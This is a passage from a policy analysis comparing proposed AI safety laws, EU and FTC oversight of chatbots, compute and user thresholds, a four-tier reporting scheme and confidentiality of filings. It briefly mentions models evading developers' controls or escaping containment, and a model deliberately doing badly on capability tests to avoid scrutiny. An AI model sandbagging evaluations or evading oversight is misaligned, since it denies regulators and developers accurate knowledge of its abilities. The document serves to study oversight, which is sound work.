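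The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in reaching internal models. Hashim and colleagues report that government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. The draft would also require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Such evaluators could have found Heron's skill at hacking before staff started using it on 1 June.

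Testing a model before internal use would delay developers more than testing it before release. A government can run a month-long pre-release test while staff use the model internally and engineers prepare the launch, so the test need not delay anything. If a 30-day test had to come before internal use, Heron's developer would lose a month of work with its best model. Companies also update internal models often, and an evaluator who needed 30 days for each version could not keep up with a new one every two weeks. The rule would therefore need a sensible definition of a new deployment, and evaluators would probably have to start testing unfinished versions during training.

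Staffing looks more manageable if few companies are covered. Ten evaluators at each of five companies would be 50 people, a large addition to an office the size of CAISI but a small one for the federal government. ARI's blueprint also starts with government examiners, and would bring in private verifiers only if a competent market for them developed. ARI expects officials could keep up their expertise but might eventually have too many examinations to do. Even with private verifiers, the government would do some testing in every risk area so that it could judge their work.

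The SAFE AI Act is also the first of these bills to deal directly with the speed of AI progress. CAISI could require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources that go into developing models. It could also require a set level of meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. To use these powers, CAISI would need to know how fast capabilities were growing and how much of the research AI was doing. ARI's quarterly filings would supply some of this information. But the problems with the figures would matter much more if a legal limit depended on them, because a company close to its limit would have good reason to describe an AI's work as supervised.

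Most of the act would take effect 18 months after it passed, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. If training efficiency keeps improving at the sixfold annual rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, the computing power needed for a given ability would fall about fifteenfold in that time. Hiring evaluators and writing standards takes time, but Congress could ask for simple notices of internal deployment much sooner.

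Maloy is the only Republican sponsor of any of the three. Bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would have to be reintroduced if they did not pass by then. Beyer has said he and his colleagues are still seeking comments on their text.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

OpenAI's blueprint would require new frontier models to pass a federal review, run through CAISI, before release, and would rely on private assessors to examine them. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that the review would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every release. It also questions the need for a private assessment industry, which would have to be built from nothing. Because there are only about five frontier companies to examine, government testing might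 be faster and more independent.

The same critique finds the plan's treatment of liability undeveloped. OpenAI accepts that developers should be liable for severe harms, with no blanket exemption for those that follow the rules, but states this only as a principle. The details matter because a company that expected to pay for damage would have a reason to take its other duties seriously. A check made only at release would also miss unreleased models like the one behind the Hugging Face breach.

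Anthropic's proposal is a full draft bill, which Politico obtained and published in October 2026. Developers would have to write safety frameworks, publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Independent evaluators would examine each company periodically. If they found an imminent risk of a kind the bill lists, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

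The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model evading its developer's controls. The department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. Heron's break-in would fall far short of this standard. Officials might have trouble meeting it even for a model as capable as Mythos Preview, because a dangerous ability doesn't by itself make an attack imminent.

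ARI would also let a court decide, but only after the model had been stopped. Under its blueprint, an emergency order would suspend a model at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government had asked a court to extend it. If it had, the model would stay suspended while the judge considered the case, up to a fixed limit. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would keep running while the case was argued. ARI's version is safer if the officials are right but less fair to the company if they are wrong. After the June export controls, Anthropic has an obvious reason to prefer its own version.

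Critics saw that reason as the bill's main purpose. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. A judge would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the bill does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

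The evaluators are another weak point. They would register with the department but could certify themselves, and the companies they examined could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. ARI's plan guards against this by sending fees through a fund that the regulator controls, limiting how much of a verifier's income can come from one developer, and requiring verifiers to rotate.

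The draft would also override state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and would give the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or models. Only Congress could then strengthen the rules, which is a poor arrangement for a technology that changes within months. Hashim does say, though, that the draft handles companies' security, models that escape containment, and automated research better than the July version of the FRONTIER Act. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it.

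## Systems that matter because of how many people use them

The plans in Congress deal mainly with what the most capable models can do, but a chatbot with ordinary abilities can also cause serious harm if enough people use it. A societal-impact system is one that matters because very many people use or depend on it, however capable it is.

Scale alone can make a rare fault serious. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users who each have ten conversations a month, and an update makes it give dangerous medical advice in one in 10,000 conversations. It would then give such advice in 100,000 conversations a month. A developer that checked 3,000 conversations before releasing the update would have had about a one in four chance of seeing the fault at least once. People may also come to depend on a chatbot for company or advice and be upset when it changes. And if much of a country gets its answers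 from one product, that product influences what people there believe.

A model that can find unknown software flaws is a national-security risk even if only one criminal gets hold of it, so officials want its test results before release. The harm from a societal-impact system depends instead on who uses it, for how long and in what state of mind, and the developer learns most of this after launch. Officials therefore need reports for as long as the product is on sale, covering usage data, research on users, complaints, and comparisons from before and after each change to the product.

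The two kinds of risk often come from different products. Officials worried about Mythos Preview when only a limited set of partners could use it. A companion chatbot built on an older model might have tens of millions of users but be useless for hacking.

### The European threshold of 45 million users

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Its heaviest tier of duties applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT is the first generative AI service in this tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search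 engine’ in the EU*. The tier now contains 28 services, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026).

OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It must then assess and reduce the risks its service poses to minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security, and the risk that it spreads illegal content. The DSA requires an assessment at least once a year, and another before the company adds a feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. Independent auditors check the company's compliance. The Commission receives the full reports, and the company later publishes a version from which it may remove confidential information.

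Article 40 also lets the Commission or the regulator in the company's home country demand the data it needs to check compliance, and require the company to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. An official could ask, for example, how ChatGPT chooses which news sites to cite and what OpenAI tested before it last changed the method, though OpenAI does not need permission to make such a change.

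The DSA also gives outside researchers access to data, which the AI Act's filings do not. Researchers approved by a national regulator can request non-public data to study systemic risks and whether the company's countermeasures work. To be approved, they must be independent of commercial interests, able to keep data secure and willing to publish their results. Researchers without this approval still have a right to data that is publicly accessible on the service. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) gives the example of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that is using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries divert readers from news sites.

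The designation may exclude much of what people do with ChatGPT. OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search function, three and a half times the threshold, but many more people use the chatbot without searching the web. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the decision as covering ChatGPT's retrieval of information but not its conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare it to the designation of Snapchat, which covered the social network but not the messaging service. They think the chat function could still be covered, because OpenAI must also assess "related systems", and chat may be one. If that argument fails, the Commission could learn in detail how ChatGPT picks its sources but little about people who talk to it for hours a day, such as lonely teenagers.

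A user threshold also takes effect late. The Commission was already considering the designation in October 2025, so ChatGPT will have gone more than a year without the extra duties. The delay is tolerable for harm that builds up slowly, but an update to a popular chatbot can affect all its users within days.

### The American orders to seven chatbot companies

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection and competition agency, has no user threshold. In September 2025 it voted 3-0 to order seven companies to explain how their chatbots affect children and teenagers. The FTC (2025) listed them as Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for broad studies without a specific law-enforcement purpose.

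The FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information from Companies* justifies the study by citing media reports that some companies had released AI companions without adequately checking their effects on children's safety and privacy. The agency defined a companion broadly, as a program that can simulate human-like communication by offering, for example, emotional support, advice or entertainment. General chatbots such as ChatGPT fit that definition.

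The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report*, the template for the orders to all seven companies, gives each company 45 days to respond and requires a company official to swear to the response. The order covers the period since January 2022 and includes products still in development.

| Subject | What each company must supply |
|---|---|
| Use | Monthly user numbers, and how long people spend with the product, by age group |
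| Design | Steps taken to make people use it more; the 100 most popular characters in each age group |
| Safety tests | Harms the company looked for before and after each release; safeguards it rejected, and why; the job title of whoever approved the release |
| Complaints | Monthly numbers by topic and age group; the complaints themselves, without names; concerns that staff raised |
| Personal data | What the company collects, how long it keeps it, and who can see it |

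The questions about time are well chosen because they cover the 75th and 95th percentiles as well as the median. Suppose a product has two million teenage users whose median use is ten minutes a day. If the 95th percentile is four hours, 100,000 of them use it for more than four hours a day. These teenagers are the most likely to depend on the product, and an average would not reveal them. The question about rejected safeguards is also valuable, since companies have little reason to publish that information.

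The FTC has not yet published any findings from the study. In June 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that the companies were cooperating and data was arriving. He expected to publish a report in 2027, and said such studies usually take about five years. The FTC had chosen the companies "very selectively" to save time, because he didn't want the report to describe an industry that no longer existed. Even so, the companies will probably have replaced many of the models they described by the time the report appears.

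Ferguson hopes the report will help Congress and state legislators, who have mostly had to rely on anecdotes and high-profile cases. Families have filed at least 20 wrongful-death cases against AI companies, and more than 35 states have introduced or enacted restrictions on companion chatbots. Good data on heavy use by children would help with such laws even if the data were two years old, but would come too late to stop a harmful update. Unlike the DSA, the orders do not require companies to keep reporting.

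On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent separate demands, each more than 50 pages long, to OpenAI and Anthropic. They ask for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency confirmed the subpoenas but declined further comment. The demands are meant to gather evidence for possible lawsuits, so the companies have a strong reason to volunteer nothing. In June Ferguson had said "I don't want to learn about the market through enforcement", but by October his agency was both studying chatbot companies and investigating two developers.

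### Why a civil regulator should receive it

*Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) describes the FTC as the only federal agency legally required to both protect consumers and promote competition in most sectors of the economy. Its work includes children's privacy. It can compare a company's promises to parents with the company's own research, sue if the two don't match, and publish its findings in general terms.

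An intelligence agency is poorly placed to do any of this. Its classified knowledge of weapons and hacking helps it interpret a test of Mythos Preview but not a rise in complaints from parents. It would probably keep its conclusions from the doctors, teachers and families who could act on them. It would also hold records about millions of its own country's citizens, which it could use for purposes unrelated to chatbot safety.

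The FTC also has weaknesses as a recipient. Lima-Strong (2026) reports that by April 2026 it had only two of its five commissioners, because President Trump had fired the Democratic ones, and that senators questioned the remaining two about their independence. Ferguson, who leads the FTC, also co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, which responds to security incidents and announced in October that AI companies must immediately report and fix incidents. A law that relied on the FTC would need to specify when, if ever, the agency may pass user data to security officials.

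Critics also accuse the agency of overreach. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) recalls that in 1978 the FTC proposed limits on television advertisements for sugary foods aimed at children, after which Congress cut back its powers. That history is a good argument for collecting evidence, as the 2025 orders do, before restricting a product.

### What officials could learn about users

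People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages, debts and politics. The FTC's definition of personal information in the orders includes health data, religion, sexual orientation, political beliefs and the text of users' conversations. A government that asks for evidence about a chatbot's effects may therefore end up with intimate information about the people it wants to protect.

The FTC's orders require companies to remove identifying details from complaints and to talk to the agency's lawyers before sending medical records or identifiers such as passport numbers. The orders do not seek information that communications-privacy law prohibits companies from disclosing. The FTC will report confidential commercial information only in aggregated or anonymous form, and with some exceptions it must give a company ten days' notice before disclosing a submission marked confidential. This notice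 mainly protects the company, because users don't receive it.

Removing names may not be enough, because a complaint about a 14-year-old swimmer in a town of 3,000 people could identify the child to anyone who lives there. The orders also ask for representative samples of what chatbots told users about certain subjects, and they define these outputs to include full or partial transcripts, so the agency could receive some real conversations. Even a table can reveal too much if it shows that one child under 13 complained about one character in March. Companies could reduce that risk by leaving out any group with fewer than, say, ten people.

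Reporting use by age group creates a further problem. A company can report use by 13-year-olds only if it knows which of its users are 13, so a demand for these figures may encourage it to check everyone's identity documents or guess ages from conversations.

Officials can answer most of their questions with counts and percentiles, without reading anyone's conversations. When someone needs to read the text, vetted researchers could do so under strict security and give the government only their findings. In Virginia, JCOTS's *Supplementary Report* (2026), written for state legislators, recommends both mandatory transparency and default settings that respect users' privacy. These limits matter even if no official ever misuses the data, because people who suspect that the government reads their chats may stop asking about an addiction or a politician.

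### A chatbot before an election

Some risks belong in both categories. Suppose a chatbot has 12 million users in one country. Three weeks before an election, its developer releases an update, after which it describes one party more favourably than the others. If one user in ten asks about the parties, and the slant changes the votes of one in a hundred of those users, 12,000 votes change. That is enough to decide a very close election but not most others.

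Outside researchers could detect the slant by asking the chatbot the same questions many times, but only the developer knows how many people asked, what answers they got and what the update changed. The DSA requires very large services to assess risks to elections, and the AI Act's Code of Practice counts harmful manipulation as a systemic risk for the most advanced models. But the yearly DSA assessment could come months too late, and the developer might not consider a routine update a feature with a critical impact. The Commission could demand data during those three weeks only if something had prompted it to ask.

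The cause of the slant determines who else should know. If it came from the developer's own training, a civil regulator should handle it. If a foreign intelligence service planted hundreds of websites for the chatbot to find and repeat, the country's security services should also know, because they may recognise the sites. They would need the list of websites and the dates on which the chatbot cited them, but not the identities of the voters who asked.

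Governments also have a stake in election results, so it is risky to let them judge a chatbot's politics. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about chatbots' answers. An agency whose leaders the president can remove might find bias mostly in answers that displease the president. It would be safer for independent researchers to measure bias with published methods, and for the regulator only to make sure they get the data.

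A company may therefore have to report on the same product for both reasons. OpenAI is already in roughly this position. Officials reviewed GPT-5.6 before its broad launch, and the Commission regulates ChatGPT because of how many people use it.

### Whether "societal impact" is too vague

The Commission justified its August designations by citing the services' "large impact on our citizens and society", as quoted by Search Engine Journal. Such a phrase would be a bad legal test for deciding which developers a law covers. A developer couldn't tell whether it was covered until an official decided, and the official could single out companies the government disliked.

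The DSA avoids this because its trigger is a number of users. Companies already count their users for advertisers and investors, and can see months ahead that they are approaching 45 million. Better training methods can make a compute threshold obsolete, but not this one, because it does not depend on how a company trained its model.

User counts can still be disputed. Someone who uses a chatbot on a phone and a laptop without logging in may be counted twice. If a bank builds its assistant on another company's model, both companies could claim, or deny, that the bank's customers are their users. PPC Land (2026) notes that the August designations also relied on figures the companies declared themselves. These problems matter little for a service with three and a half times the threshold number of users, but they would matter for one close to it, with 44 million.

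A bigger weakness is that the number of users measures reach but is a poor measure of dependence. Two million teenagers who each spend three hours a day with a companion chatbot use it for a total of six million hours a day, while fifty million people who each spend three minutes a day with a search tool use it for 2.5 million. Only the search tool would exceed the EU's threshold. The FTC could include smaller companies because it chose the recipients individually, but no company could have predicted which ones it would choose. A second trigger based on hours of use by minors would be nearly as precise as a user count, though companies would have to estimate users' ages.

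The duties can also be vague even when the trigger is precise. Once ChatGPT is over the threshold, OpenAI must assess its effects on mental well-being, but there is no agreed measure of these, and two companies might assess them so differently that nobody could compare the results. This part of the objection is sound, but it is less serious for a duty to report than for a ban, because a regulator can ask for more if an assessment lacks detail. The Commission can still fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover if it breaks the DSA by misjudging what the law requires.

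## Five invented models under each set of rules

Triggers such as training compute and user numbers are only proxies for danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes a useful threshold as a pragmatic compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what people can measure. Lawmakers have chosen different thresholds, so a developer that must report under one law may not have to under another. Five invented models show where the laws differ.

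| Model | Training compute | Developer's revenue last year | Abilities | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, large hacking model | 2 × 10^26 | $20 billion | Finds and exploits unknown software flaws | Staff only, until release |
| B, efficient hacking model | 5 × 10^24 | $2 billion | Equal to A in hacking and in general | Staff only, until release |
| C, companion chatbot | 5 × 10^23 | $600 million | Ordinary | 100 million, half of them in the EU |
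| D, open model | 3 × 10^25 | $50 million | About a year behind the best | Anyone who downloads it |
| E, biological design model | 2 × 10^23 | $100 million | Could help an expert make a pathogen worse | Research laboratories |

All five developers are American, obey the law and plan to sell in California and the EU. Those with models in the AI Act's upper tier follow the Code of Practice. None has another model above any threshold. Each settles its plans on 1 November, trains from 1 February to 30 April, lets staff use the model from 1 May and releases it on 1 September. C replaces the model inside an existing app that does not search the web.

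For the 2026 federal review, A and B score above the secret threshold for hacking, and the other three score below it. The developers of A and B volunteer for the review and give their models to trusted partners on 1 August. Biden's 2023 order is still in force in this example, and developers report training before it starts.

| Model | 2023 order | AI Act | California's SB 53 | 2026 federal review | Digital Services Act |
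|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes: Commerce Department, before 1 February | Yes: AI Office, by 15 November | Yes: emergency office, about 30 June | Yes: federal testers, from 2 July | No |
| B | No | Yes, but with no early notice: AI Office, 1 September | No | Yes: federal testers, from 2 July | No |
| C | No | Lower tier only: AI Office, if it asks | No | No | Unclear: European Commission, four months after any designation |
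| D | No | Yes: AI Office, by 15 November | No | No | No |
| E | Yes: Commerce Department, before 1 February | No | No | No | No |

Four of the five sets of rules cover model A. Only the 2023 order covers model E, and Trump revoked it, so today no official listed in the table would hear about E.

### Dangerous models that the rules miss

The most worrying gap is in the coverage of B, because B can do everything A can. Its developer doesn't have to report anything to California, and American officials hear about B only if the developer volunteers the information. Under the AI Act, B belongs in the upper tier because its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat compute as the only trigger for notification until the Commission adopts further measures, although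 the Act could be read as requiring early notice of any model with such capabilities. Under the Guidelines, the AI Office might first hear about B from its Model Report on 1 September, more than nine months after it heard about A. If the developer decided that B was not among the most advanced models, it would send no report.

Model E falls outside most of the rules because it is specialised. It was trained with enough compute to count as a general-purpose model under the European guidelines, but it generates DNA and protein sequences rather than language. California's law covers only models trained on broad data for general uses, and the federal review tests only hacking ability.

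Even the 2023 order did not clearly cover E. As a specialised model with ten billion parameters, E would be too narrow and too small to meet the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which CNAS (2023) quotes. The separate threshold for biological data would have required E's developer to report, but the developer could have argued that the definition excluded E.

C has 50 million European users, above the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million, but the top tier covers only platforms and search engines. According to Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, classification depends on what a service does, not what it calls itself. ChatGPT qualified because it searches the web, and C does not. C might count as a platform if its users could publish chatbot characters for one another. *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes*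 (Figueiredo and Brandstätter, 2025) describes such products as in a regulatory grey zone.

That leaves a serious gap for children. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, draws on tests of Replika, Character AI and Snapchat's My AI. It describes how memory, emotional mirroring and constant availability create something like a relationship, with particular risks for minors. If the Commission did designate C, the developer would probably have four months to comply, the period that *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports for the three services in its title.

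Under the AI Act, the Commission could also move C into the upper tier because of its reach. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research centre, proposes a way to measure reach, since a model's biases matter more when many people use it. The Act currently presumes high impact only for models with at least 10,000 registered business users, so the presumption doesn't cover C, whose users are consumers.

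Model A could also fall into a gap if its developer kept it for internal use and never sold it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act covers such models. The Act excludes research and development, but its preamble treats a model as on the market once the company builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. An internal coding agent arguably fits that description. Pistillo finds this argument more persuasive than stretching "placing on the market" to include any business use. Until a court decides, a developer with no plans to sell could reasonably say that it has no obligations to the AI Office.

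### Needless catches

The start-up that developed D has $50 million in revenue and a model a year behind the best, yet it must write a safety framework and a full Model Report for the AI Office. The Act's exemption for open models does not apply in the upper tier. The start-up can argue that D lacks high-impact capabilities, and under the guidelines the Commission would consider D's test scores and how far its compute exceeds the threshold. The standard also rises as the best models improve, which strengthens the start-up's case. But the start-up has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

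Officials still have a good reason to see D's test results before release, because anyone can then download the model, remove its safeguards and keep a copy forever. They have much less reason to demand the same reports for D as for A.

The 2023 order's biological threshold could likewise require needless reports. If E designed only enzymes for washing powder, its developer would still have had to submit the same reports.

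As training compute grows, fixed thresholds will needlessly catch more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will have passed 10^26. A threshold set relative to the largest model yet trained would catch a steadier number, with a median forecast of about 15 models a year if it were set at a tenth of that model's compute.

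But which models are covered depends heavily on the fraction chosen. A threshold of a tenth of the estimate of 9.4 × 10^26 operations for GPT-6 Astra would cover A and exclude D. A threshold of about a third would exclude both, and one of about a thirty-second would cover both, with D included by a margin of about two per cent. A relative threshold also depends on a figure that the leading company may not publish.

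### How a developer could stay under each line

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler argue that developers can't easily evade a compute threshold, because with the same methods, less compute produces a weaker model. They regard better methods as ordinary progress, not evasion, but officials still miss a model that better methods keep below the threshold. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), Pistillo and Villalobos estimate how much training compute several techniques can save.

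| Technique | How it works | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|
| Model reuse | A new model learns from an existing one | Up to about tenfold |
| Model expansion | The developer enlarges a trained model instead of starting again | 20 to 76 per cent |
| More computing power in use | The finished model uses 100 to 1,000 times more for each task | About a hundredfold |

B was trained with a fortieth of A's compute, so extra computing power in use could in principle account for the whole difference. Each attack with B would then cost much more to run, which might deter a petty criminal but not a foreign intelligence service. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that many methods of using extra computing power this way stop helping beyond some point, but that developers are quickly raising that limit. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing compute rules and finds none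 that imposes a duty based on computing power used after training.

Each rule also has weaknesses of its own:

- **2023 order.** E's developer could add enough ordinary text that biological sequences no longer made up most of the training data. The threshold would then rise a thousandfold, to 10^26.
- **AI Act.** A company could start from D and train it further on hacking. The European Commission regards a company that modifies someone else's model as a developer in its own right only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. For D, that is 10^25 operations.
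- **California.** The revenue test looks at the previous calendar year. A company that grew from $300 million in 2027 to $3 billion in 2028 would not count as large until January 2029.
- **2026 federal review.** A developer could decline to take part, or submit an early version and improve it afterwards.
- **Digital Services Act.** A company could leave out web search, or divide its users among several apps with fewer than 45 million each, although the Commission might treat these as one service.

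A dishonest developer could report too low a figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that the compute rules in Europe and America rely on developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them. Officials could at least ask for two estimates, one based on the hardware and one on the size of the model and its data, and question the developer if the two differed widely. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* discusses both methods of estimation.

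Clear accounting rules would leave less room for argument. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes that developers count and itemise all the compute a project uses, including discarded work, but exclude compute that others have already used to produce open resources. A company that added 8 × 10^25 operations to D would then report 8 × 10^25, although 1.1 × 10^26 went into the resulting model.

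### Combining triggers

A law can cover only developers that meet all of its triggers, or any developer that meets at least one. Of the five developers, only A's meets both of California's tests, compute and revenue. If either test were enough, the law would also cover the developers of B and C, along with any supermarket chain with enough revenue that trained a small model to forecast demand. It still wouldn't cover the developers of D and E.

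Brundage and colleagues would define frontier AI by performance, as systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of tests. This definition correctly treats A and B alike, and it puts D on the borderline. Nobody can apply it before a model is trained, so it works better as a second check than as the first.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests keeping the threshold of 10^26 operations and adding a much lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose later training lets them benefit from extra computing power when they are used. This would cover A and B, and D if its developer had trained it that way. Since leading developers now routinely train models to reason at length, the lower threshold might become the main one in practice.

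A low threshold is manageable if crossing it leads only to a short filing. *Beyond Training* therefore favours compute as a first screen, followed by tests and monitoring. Suppose 300 models a year cross the threshold and a full review takes officials 500 hours. Reviewing every model would take 150,000 hours, or about 85 full-time staff. Spending five hours on each short filing and fully reviewing only the 40 most worrying models would take 21,500 hours, or about 12 staff.

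### A scheme with four tiers

The following scheme is illustrative, and a legislature would have to adjust its round numbers. A government testing office receives the filings in the first three tiers, and a consumer regulator receives those in the fourth. A "danger level" here means a published standard, such as the ability to break into a well-defended company network without help.

| Tier | What puts a model in it | What the developer files | Models |
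|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Planned compute above 10^24, or above 10^23 if at least a tenth of the data is biological sequences | Before training: a short notice. Before internal use: scores on brief standard tests | A, B, D, E |
| Full report | A score close to a danger level, or compute of at least a tenth of the largest run on file | Full test results with sample logs, safeguards, security and internal use; quarterly updates; prompt notice of incidents | A, B, E |
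| Government testing | A score above a danger level | Access to the model, including a version without safeguards | A, B, perhaps E |
| Wide use | Monthly users equal to a tenth of the population, or 50 million hours of use a month by minors | Use by age group, complaints, and test results before and after major updates | C |

The notice can be short. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) suggests including the expected dates and compute and a description of the training data, including how much of it is biological. The testing office would also learn the size of the largest training run from these notices, so it could set a relative threshold without relying on public estimates.

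This scheme helps most with B. If notices were due two weeks after a developer settled its plans, officials would hear about B by 15 November. They would have its hacking scores by 1 May and could begin testing it as the developer's staff started to use it. Under the current review, they would get access on 2 July, and only if the developer offered it. The start-up developing D would send a short notice and some test scores, and would hear nothing more unless the scores were surprising. E's developer would file a full report if biology tests showed a dangerous ability, but would have little to file if the model designed only enzymes.

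The brief tests would have to specify how much computing power a model may use for each task. An office that tested B only at a low setting might place it below a danger level that it would exceed at a high setting. Testers could run most tasks at an ordinary setting and a few with a hundred times as much computing power. They should also test the whole system that customers will use, because E may be far more dangerous when a chatbot explains its results to a novice.

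None of the tiers requires permission to train or release a model, so officials would need a separate legal power to stop A.

### Where the scheme would fail

Two checks in a row miss more dangerous models than either check alone. If the compute threshold covers 90 per cent of dangerous models and the brief tests recognise 80 per cent of those, officials fully review only 72 per cent. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test. The relative compute threshold protects against this for A, which would need a full report whatever it scored. B used too little compute to meet that threshold, so whether it needed a full report would depend on its scores.

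An official who reads a full report may notice something strange that no standard test measures, but nobody would write such a report about a model with reassuring scores. The office could reduce this problem by asking each year for full reports on a few such models, chosen at random.

The rules would still be hard to apply to open models after release. A company that trained D further on hacking with 9 × 10^24 operations would have to file a notice, although it might not count as the model's developer under the AI Act. An anonymous group abroad could do the same training and file nothing. Small biology laboratories might not know that the rule applied to them, and one that used 9 × 10^22 operations would fall below the threshold.

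Like any user threshold, the wide-use tier applies only once an app has many users, so an app like C could harm its first few million teenagers without filing anything. A lower threshold would help them but would also cover many harmless apps.

The thresholds for planned compute would need frequent revision. If training efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, a developer could train a model as capable as B a year later with about 8 × 10^23 operations, below the threshold for a notice. By then officials would know about the dangerous ability from B and would have had a year to prepare. They would have no such warning if the first model with a dangerous ability was trained with compute below the threshold. The testing office would therefore need the power to lower the threshold without a new law and enough staff to read the additional notices.

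## Commercial confidentiality and the security of what is filed

The more a developer files, the more it can lose if the files get out. If one office held test results, security arrangements and training plans from every leading developer, competitors and foreign intelligence services would want to steal them. Developers also worry that a journalist could legally obtain a filing by requesting it. How seriously to take these worries depends on why the company wants a particular fact kept secret.

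### Value, danger and embarrassment

A company may want to hide a fact because rivals could profit from it, because somebody could use it to do harm, or because it makes the company look bad. Only the first two are good reasons for the law to protect it.

Nuclear physicists provide an early example of secrecy for the sake of safety. In 1940 Leo Szilard and others, who had no product to protect, began to withhold results that might have helped Nazi Germany build an atomic bomb. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes one unpublished report, which showed that graphite would work very well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong, gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough.

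Officials can tell the reasons for secrecy apart by asking who would gain from learning the fact, and for how long. Suppose the biology filter on a hypothetical model, Heron, failed for some customers. A criminal could exploit the gap until the developer repairs the filter. After that, the people who gain from knowing are the affected customers, regulators and anyone thinking of suing, so there is no longer a reason to keep the failure secret. A new training method stays valuable to competitors until they work it out themselves.

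Companies have little incentive to draw these distinctions. Since 2018, Oregon has required drug manufacturers to explain large price rises to the state, and lets them mark parts of their reports as trade secrets. By May 2020, manufacturers had made 4,865 such claims in 1,112 reports, more than four per report, according to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). The state agency's count had passed 10,500 by the end of 2023. According to Courthouse News, Oregon's lawyer told the judges that everything one manufacturer had marked secret was already on public websites or in public filings. That was one side's account of one company, but the volume of claims suggests that little deters companies from marking things secret.

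A reasonable argument for sparing companies some embarrassment is that people report more near misses when they don't expect public blame. American pilots, for example, report mistakes to NASA, which removes the names before anyone else sees the reports. But this argument supports delaying or anonymizing publication more than keeping reports secret permanently, and anonymity works poorly when only half a dozen companies could have had the incident.

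### What is worth asking for

Some information is very useful to officials and would do little damage in the wrong hands, while other information is of little use to them and would do a lot of damage. A rough grading might look like this.

| Information | Use to officials | Cost if it leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of test results | High: show which models need attention | Low, unless they reveal an unrepaired weakness |
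| Incident reports | High | High until the company fixes the fault, then low |
| Usage figures by age group | High for a consumer regulator | Moderate: rivals learn which products are growing |
| Dates and compute of planned training | High for early notice | Moderate, and fades within months |
| Full test logs | High for specialists | High if they contain working attacks or laboratory instructions |
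| Layout of security systems | Moderate: officials mostly need to know how strong they are | High: a guide for thieves |
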